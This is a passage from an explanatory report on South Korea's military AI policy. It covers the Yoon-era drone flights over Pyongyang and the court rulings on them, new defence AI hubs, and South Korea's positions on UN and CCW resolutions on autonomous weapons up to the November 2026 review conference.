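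The communiqué's paragraph on technology does not mention responsible use, human control or legal review, although both governments had supported the Blueprint for Action seven weeks earlier. The omission may not mean much, since defence ministers' communiqués cover many subjects and this one also had to address North Korean troops in Russia. Still, joint research would have been a natural place to apply the Blueprint. If South Korean and American forces are to operate drones as one fleet, they need to agree on when a person must approve a strike.

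In another paragraph, Kim and Austin condemned North Korea for past drone incursions into the South and called on all parties to respect the Korean War armistice. By then, Kim was himself involved in a drone operation.

### Martial law and the drones over Pyongyang

Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly forced him to lift it within hours. Kim resigned on 5 December. On 19 February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison and Kim to 30 years for insurrection, according to a photo caption in The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* (2026). The verdict does not appear to be final. HuffPost Korea's *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* (박, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 judges in the separate drone case still described the insurrection trial as under way.

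Kim also received a three-year sentence in June 2026 for leaking military secrets. Xinhua reported that he had given a former head of the Defense Intelligence Command, by then a civilian, a list of about 40 special forces agents who were to form an investigative unit under martial law.

The drone case concerns flights to Pyongyang around October 2024. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law only in a war or a comparable national emergency. The special counsel, Cho Eun-suk, argued that Yoon, Kim and Yeo In-hyung, head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, tried to create such an emergency. They allegedly had the Drone Operations Command send drones over the border to provoke North Korea into retaliating, and were prepared to risk anything from a local clash to all-out war. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*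 (2026) reports that the special counsel also argued that a drone crash exposed classified information about operations and equipment.

The Seoul Central District Court accepted the main charges on 12 June 2026 and sentenced Yoon and Kim to 30 years in prison each. The principal offence was "benefiting the enemy", which some English reports translate as general treason. Yoon's lawyers appealed the same day (Xinhua, *S. Korean ex-president Yoon's legal team files appeal against general treason sentence*, 2026).

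On 4 December the Seoul High Court reduced both sentences to 23 years. It interpreted the main offence more narrowly than the lower court had, ruling that it requires actual harm to the country's military interests, not just a risk of armed conflict, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). It also found that prosecutors had not sufficiently proved any intent to leak secrets such as the drones' flight paths. The judges treated the flights as a single act that broke the laws on both benefiting the enemy and abuse of authority. In such cases, 박 explains, the court sentences according to the more serious offence.

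News reports disagree about whether the court found actual harm to military interests. 박 writes that the judges found none. Xinhua's Chinese report by 张 and 孙 (2026), *尹锡悦涉"无人机事件"案二审被判有期徒刑23年*, says that they upheld the conviction for benefiting the enemy and found that the operation had harmed those interests in several ways. Xinhua's account fits the outcome better, because if the offence requires actual harm and the conviction stands, the court must have found some. Most likely it rejected some kinds of harm that prosecutors had alleged and accepted others.

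The judges called the plan to provoke North Korea "highly reprehensible" and found that Yoon had approved it to create the conditions for martial law. They reduced Yeo's sentence from 15 years to 10. Kim Yong-dae, who led the Drone Operations Command, received a sentence of two and a half years, suspended for four years. It was not known on the day of the ruling whether either side would appeal to the Supreme Court.

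None of these accounts mentions AI in the drones, so the case does not show how Kim's ministry used AI, but it is relevant to command responsibility. The Blueprint does not specify which human is responsible when a military system causes harm. In this case, a national court decided who was responsible by looking at who had wanted the operation and who had carried it out. The two men at the top received by far the longest sentences, while the commander of the drone unit avoided prison.

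Intent would have been harder to prove if software had made part of the decision. If a border drone followed a vehicle into North Korea because its program put following the target ahead of staying within the border, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody intended the crossing. The High Court's ruling on the flight paths shows that intent can be hard to prove even when people give all the orders.

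The case also shows a limit of human control as a safeguard. The convictions concern orders from the top of the chain of command, and requiring a human to make the decision would not have prevented those orders. That requirement protects against errors by machines and inattentive operators. Protecting against a minister who wants to start a border incident requires officers who may refuse unlawful orders and courts that can try ministers.

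### Defence AI after Kim

Kim's departure made little difference to the direction of AI policy. Acting ministers ran the ministry until July 2025, when the new president, Lee Jae-myung, appointed Ahn Gyu-back, generally regarded as the first civilian in the post since 1961. At a conference on defence AI the following month, the ministry said it had put all defence AI work under one office and planned to open the job of leading it to experts from outside the military, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced*. It was also increasing the AI budget and looking for ways to give private companies access to defence data.

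Ahn chaired a review of this work on 18 November 2025. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) sets out two long-term projects, "AI policy staff" to support the minister and "AI combat staff" to assist commanders in battle. Both are software that, like staff officers, would prepare options for somebody else to choose from. But a commander can ask a staff officer where intelligence came from and how sure he is, and can discipline him if he made it up. Software would need to be designed to allow such questioning, which is the aim of the Blueprint's principle on understanding and tracing a system's output.

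Ahn justified the effort much as Kim had justified unmanned systems, saying that with troop numbers falling, AI was "no longer optional but an essential element of military strength". The ministry's account of the meeting covers data, training, weapons and faster commercial use of AI applications, but not ethics or legal review.

The government announced a national AI Action Plan on 25 February 2026. To carry out the plan's defence part, the presidential committee on AI strategy met at Hanwha Aerospace, one of the country's largest arms manufacturers. According to DigitalToday, participants discussed an approach in which companies propose new weapons and ways of fighting to the military. Normally the armed forces say what they need and companies compete to supply it. The committee also wants a "defence foundation model", a large general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many military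 tasks. The committee's vice chairman, Lim Moon-young, hoped for stronger forces and more defence exports, the combination that had interested Kim at the Seoul summit.

Ahn's ministry also broke up the drone structure that Kim had used. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the first verdict in the Pyongyang case, it moved responsibility for drone combat from the central command to the individual services and created a new drone headquarters under the ministry. According to *Korea launches joint drone headquarters* (Bahk, 2026), the ministry also planned drone training for all 500,000 service members. Spreading control among the services may make it harder to run a secret operation through a single unit, but a minister still has the power to give orders.

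Kang Shin-chul, minister since 22 September 2026, has so far presented AI mainly as a matter of research and industry. On 12 October he opened the first of five planned defence AI hubs in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Researchers there will train humanoid and many-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and detect dangerous chemicals (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*). These are some of the least controversial military uses of AI, because the robots do very dangerous work in place of people and don't attack anyone.

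The other hubs will work on tasks closer to decisions about force. One in Seoul will use classified data for command and control, and another will work on automated target recognition for the air force. A hub in Daejeon will study agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Kang called the hubs "our first step" into a new era of warfare and spoke of combining soldiers' experience with the knowledge of universities and companies. His quoted remarks do not mention human control.

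Two days later, the army demonstrated some of this in an exercise at Yangpyeong, east of Seoul. Reconnaissance drones sent live footage for AI-assisted targeting, and mortars and suicide drones then struck the targets. Bahk (2026), in *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill*, reports that army leaders want to rely mainly on unmanned equipment, supported by human command and control. They also said that the army did not have enough operators. This shortage is awkward for a programme meant to make up for a lack of soldiers. The army could solve it by training more operators or by letting each one supervise more machines.

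## What has South Korea argued at the United Nations about autonomous weapons?

South Korea has argued that existing international law already covers autonomous weapons, that states should ban those that cannot comply with it, and that national measures can deal with the rest. It has not supported a binding treaty that goes further. It has done much more on military AI in general. In October 2024, while Kim was defence minister, South Korea and the Netherlands brought that subject to the UN General Assembly. Kim has no known role in this diplomacy, which the foreign ministry conducts.

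### Geneva and New York

States negotiate on autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, according to the CCW's *Final report* (2025). In 2023 they gave the group until 2026 to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

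The General Assembly in New York includes all UN members and votes by majority, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, proposed by Austria. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it, and eleven states abstained, including China, Israel and North Korea, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). South Korea neither voted against the resolution nor abstained.

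These talks cover only autonomous weapons, so they leave out much of what armies do with AI. The targeting system that put a shopkeeper on a strike list is not an autonomous weapon, because an officer approved his name. Palayer and Bruun (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the wider discussion of such decision-support systems began in 2023, the year of the first REAIM summit.

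### The 2024 resolution on military AI

South Korea and the Netherlands took the wider subject of military AI to the General Assembly five weeks after the Seoul summit. The UN issued their draft resolution on 16 October 2024 with 22 sponsors, including the summit's other co-hosts and the United States. Another 43 states joined later, according to the sponsor list for the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024).

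The First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament drafts before they reach the full Assembly, approved a draft resolution on military AI on 6 November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it. South Korea's delegate argued that the UN had a role to play and that the resolution would bring many countries into the discussion, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The lower total does not suggest that countries changed their minds, since 27 members did not vote. Kim was in office for the committee vote but had resigned by the final one.

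The resolution has nine operative paragraphs, the numbered part in which the Assembly acts:

1. It affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to decommissioning.
2. It encourages states to address the opportunities and challenges, nationally and internationally.
3. It encourages them to keep assessing the effects on peace and security.
4. It encourages UN bodies to share knowledge, using voluntary contributions.
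5. It encourages states to hold exchanges on responsible use.
6. It calls on states to help developing countries, on a voluntary basis.
7. It requests a report from the Secretary-General on states' views, focusing on areas other than autonomous weapons.
8. It requests that he also invite the views of companies, scientists, civil society and other organisations.
9. It puts military AI on the agenda for the following year.

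The resolution required action by a deadline only from the Secretary-General. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* describes the text as outlining a framework for international standards, which somewhat overstates its scope. The resolution mentions human control only in the preamble, which refers to safeguards that "relate to human judgment and control over the use of force", almost the same phrase as in the Blueprint. It omits the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons and does not name the REAIM summits.

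That modesty brought in states that had stayed out of the Blueprint. China, India and Israel all voted yes, according to the UN General Assembly's roll call. The vote was a considerable diplomatic success for South Korea. The resolution was the Assembly's first on the subject, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. But its sponsors included states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, such as Austria and Brazil, and states that resist one, such as the United States. They could all sponsor it because paragraph 7 left that dispute to others.

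### The 2024 vote on autonomous weapons

South Korea also voted for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, 79/62. The First Committee approved it on 5 November by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The full Assembly adopted it by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, on 2 December, the day before Yoon declared martial law. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

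South Korea's vote for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reveals little about its view of a treaty. Members noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a binding instrument but did not endorse them, and the United States, which opposes binding rules, also voted yes. Members asked the Geneva experts to finish early, preferably by the end of 2025, and arranged two days of consultations in New York that year. They also acknowledged the Seoul summit by name.

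Poland, Romania, the three Baltic states and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. Ukraine is at war with Russia and the others are close to it, so they might not have wanted even a mild text to slow their weapons programmes. South Korea also has a hostile neighbour, but it evidently did not see the resolution as a threat to its defence.

### What South Korea would ban

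South Korea set out its position most fully in joint proposals with allies. In 2023, it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and the United States in submitting draft articles to the Geneva group. The draft used essentially the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

Under the draft, states would not develop or use autonomous weapons that are designed to attack civilians or whose attacks would invariably do civilians excessive harm. States would also rule out designs for which no human command would be responsible. For all other autonomous weapons, states would adopt measures such as limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack.

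This resembles the "two-tier approach" that many supporters of a treaty favour. The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes it as banning systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and strictly regulating the others. The dispute is largely over which weapons to ban. An army that obeys the law already cannot use a weapon designed to attack civilians, so the bans in the seven states' draft would barely restrict it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

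The draft would not have required a person to approve each target. A commander could have satisfied it by limiting a drone to destroying tanks in an empty valley, perhaps for an hour. Cho's call in Seoul for "appropriate" oversight is compatible with this.

South Korea has been fairly consistent in resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2018, it was among a handful of states that opposed opening treaty negotiations in the Geneva group. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico in November 2026 that South Korea was resisting binding rules, along with the United States, Britain, Japan, Turkey and Israel. This account is second-hand and comes from unnamed people in other delegations, who may have simplified South Korea's position, but it fits the country's earlier opposition.

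South Korea has also endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States launched this non-binding text at the Hague summit in February 2023 and opened a revised version to other governments that November. Governments that endorse it agree to measures such as legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States removed from the revised version and South Korea later restored in the Seoul summit's Blueprint.

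### North Korea and the sentry guns

The best case for South Korea's caution is that a treaty would bind it but not North Korea, which is not a party to the CCW and voted against both of the 2024 resolutions. South Korea relies on mines along the border and has stayed out of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines for much the same reason. Its caution looked unusual when most of Europe had joined that treaty, but several European states have since withdrawn because of Russian threats. ThePrint lists these withdrawals among the difficulties facing the Geneva talks.

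Warning times are also short. Much of greater Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and a person cannot approve the interception of each shell in a barrage. A treaty could fairly easily exempt defences against incoming munitions, and most proposals concentrate on weapons that attack people. Weapons that guard a border against people, such as the one South Korea has built, are harder for a treaty to deal with.

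The SGR-A1 is a stationary sentry gun that Samsung Techwin, now Hanwha Aerospace, developed in the 2000s. It uses cameras and heat sensors to detect and track people, can ask them for a password, and carries a machine gun. The South Korean military tested it in the Demilitarized Zone in 2010. The manufacturer maintained that the gun could not fire unless a human operator ordered it to, but other accounts described an automatic mode.

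The SGR-A1 is a remote-controlled gun with good sensors if an operator has to give the order to fire, but an autonomous weapon of the type the ICRC wants to ban if it can fire on its own. The difference may be a software setting that no inspector could confirm by looking at the gun, so a government that expects its enemy to cheat has good reason to worry.

Supporters of the gun can argue that the Demilitarized Zone is unusually suitable for it. Few civilians are there, everyone knows the area is dangerous, and a machine does not fall asleep on guard. The gun would also reduce the number of conscripts needed for guard duty.

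But some North Korean soldiers have walked across the border to defect. A defector would not know the password, would probably be in uniform and might still be carrying a rifle. International humanitarian law forbids attacking a soldier who is clearly surrendering. A sentry could see the defector drop the rifle and raise his hands, but software might miss these gestures in fog, even if it could recognise them in daylight.

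North Korea's absence from a treaty is therefore a good reason to keep some automated defences, but a weaker reason to refuse a rule that a person must approve fire at people. If the manufacturer was right, the SGR-A1 already worked that way, and promising to keep it so would do little to weaken South Korea's defences in peacetime. It could weaken them much more in a war, when North Korea might cut the link to the operators or send more people across the border than they could deal with. South Korea could reasonably ask for a rule that takes account of this, but it would be hard to write one that didn't allow automatic fire whenever an army was under pressure.

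### The case for binding rules

States and campaigners who want a treaty first cite the danger to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving technology. PBS reported that in August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross jointly argued that the gap between what weapons can do and what the rules cover was growing. It will be harder to persuade governments to give up such weapons once their armies have bought them and trained with them. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent because states agreed on it before any army had used the lasers widely.

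Another argument is that states can easily abandon a voluntary promise. The Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons, for example, disappeared from the next summit's text without any state having to renounce it. A state that wants to leave a treaty normally has to give notice, explain why and wait for the notice period to end. Governments will still leave if they are frightened enough, as the European withdrawals from the landmine treaty show, but those governments did so openly.

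Even if the main military powers stayed out of a treaty, it could still influence what manufacturers will build and what buyers will accept. That matters for South Korea, which hopes to export military AI, because some of its customers might promise not to buy weapons that fire at people on their own. The expected absence of the main powers is the usual objection to a treaty, and a serious one, but it applies to voluntary texts too.

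South Korea could also gain from stricter rules if they made autonomous weapons harder for North Korea to obtain. This benefit is quite speculative, because North Korea has evaded sanctions for years and much of the technology is civilian.

### The votes of 2025

The New York consultations on autonomous weapons took place in May 2025. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) followed in June, as South Korea and the Netherlands had requested. The two countries then tabled a new resolution on military AI. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate who presented it said that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their national approaches.

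The First Committee approved the draft by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States, which had sponsored the previous year's version, voted against this one along with Russia. South Korea kept promoting UN discussions on military AI after its main ally began opposing them, so its resistance to a treaty on autonomous weapons does not simply follow American policy.

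The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025. That day it also adopted Austria's latest resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots had recorded 8 abstentions at the committee stage.

| Resolution | First Committee, for and against | General Assembly, for and against | Date of the Assembly's vote |
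|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 79/62 | 161–3 | 166–3 | 2 December 2024 |
| Military AI, 79/239 | 165–2 | 159–2 | 24 December 2024 |
| Autonomous weapons, 80/57 | 156–5 | 164–6 | 1 December 2025 |
| Military AI, 80/58 | 166–5 | 167–5 | 1 December 2025 |

A separate resolution demanded human control and oversight over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. South Korea did not vote against it. Britain, France and the United States did, although all three had accepted the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear decisions. The UN text was more demanding because it covered whole systems, not just "critical" actions.

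According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, states arranged three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026 under resolution 80/58, and these could cover "normative proposals and next steps". The office was to summarise the exchanges for the First Committee.

### The review conference of November 2026

The Geneva experts worked on a draft calling for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons. At their March 2026 session, the number of states ready to use it as a basis for negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Burkhalter reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that members had agreed on a definition and some basic principles. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered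 down" but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

At their review conference, which began on 16 November, the CCW's parties then had to decide whether to open those negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. About 100 states supported binding rules within a short time, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report. Russia objected to the agenda and blocked formal negotiations, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

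Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, with the expert group reporting back in 2028. They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

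South Korea and Austria can both accept this mandate without changing their positions. Stanciuc reports that France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, which could suit South Korea fairly well. South Korea's 2023 draft already separated a short list of banned designs from more flexible measures for everything else, and the country could make the bans binding without giving up any weapon it is known to have. States that want a treaty would probably ask for more, starting with a rule on weapons that fire at people.
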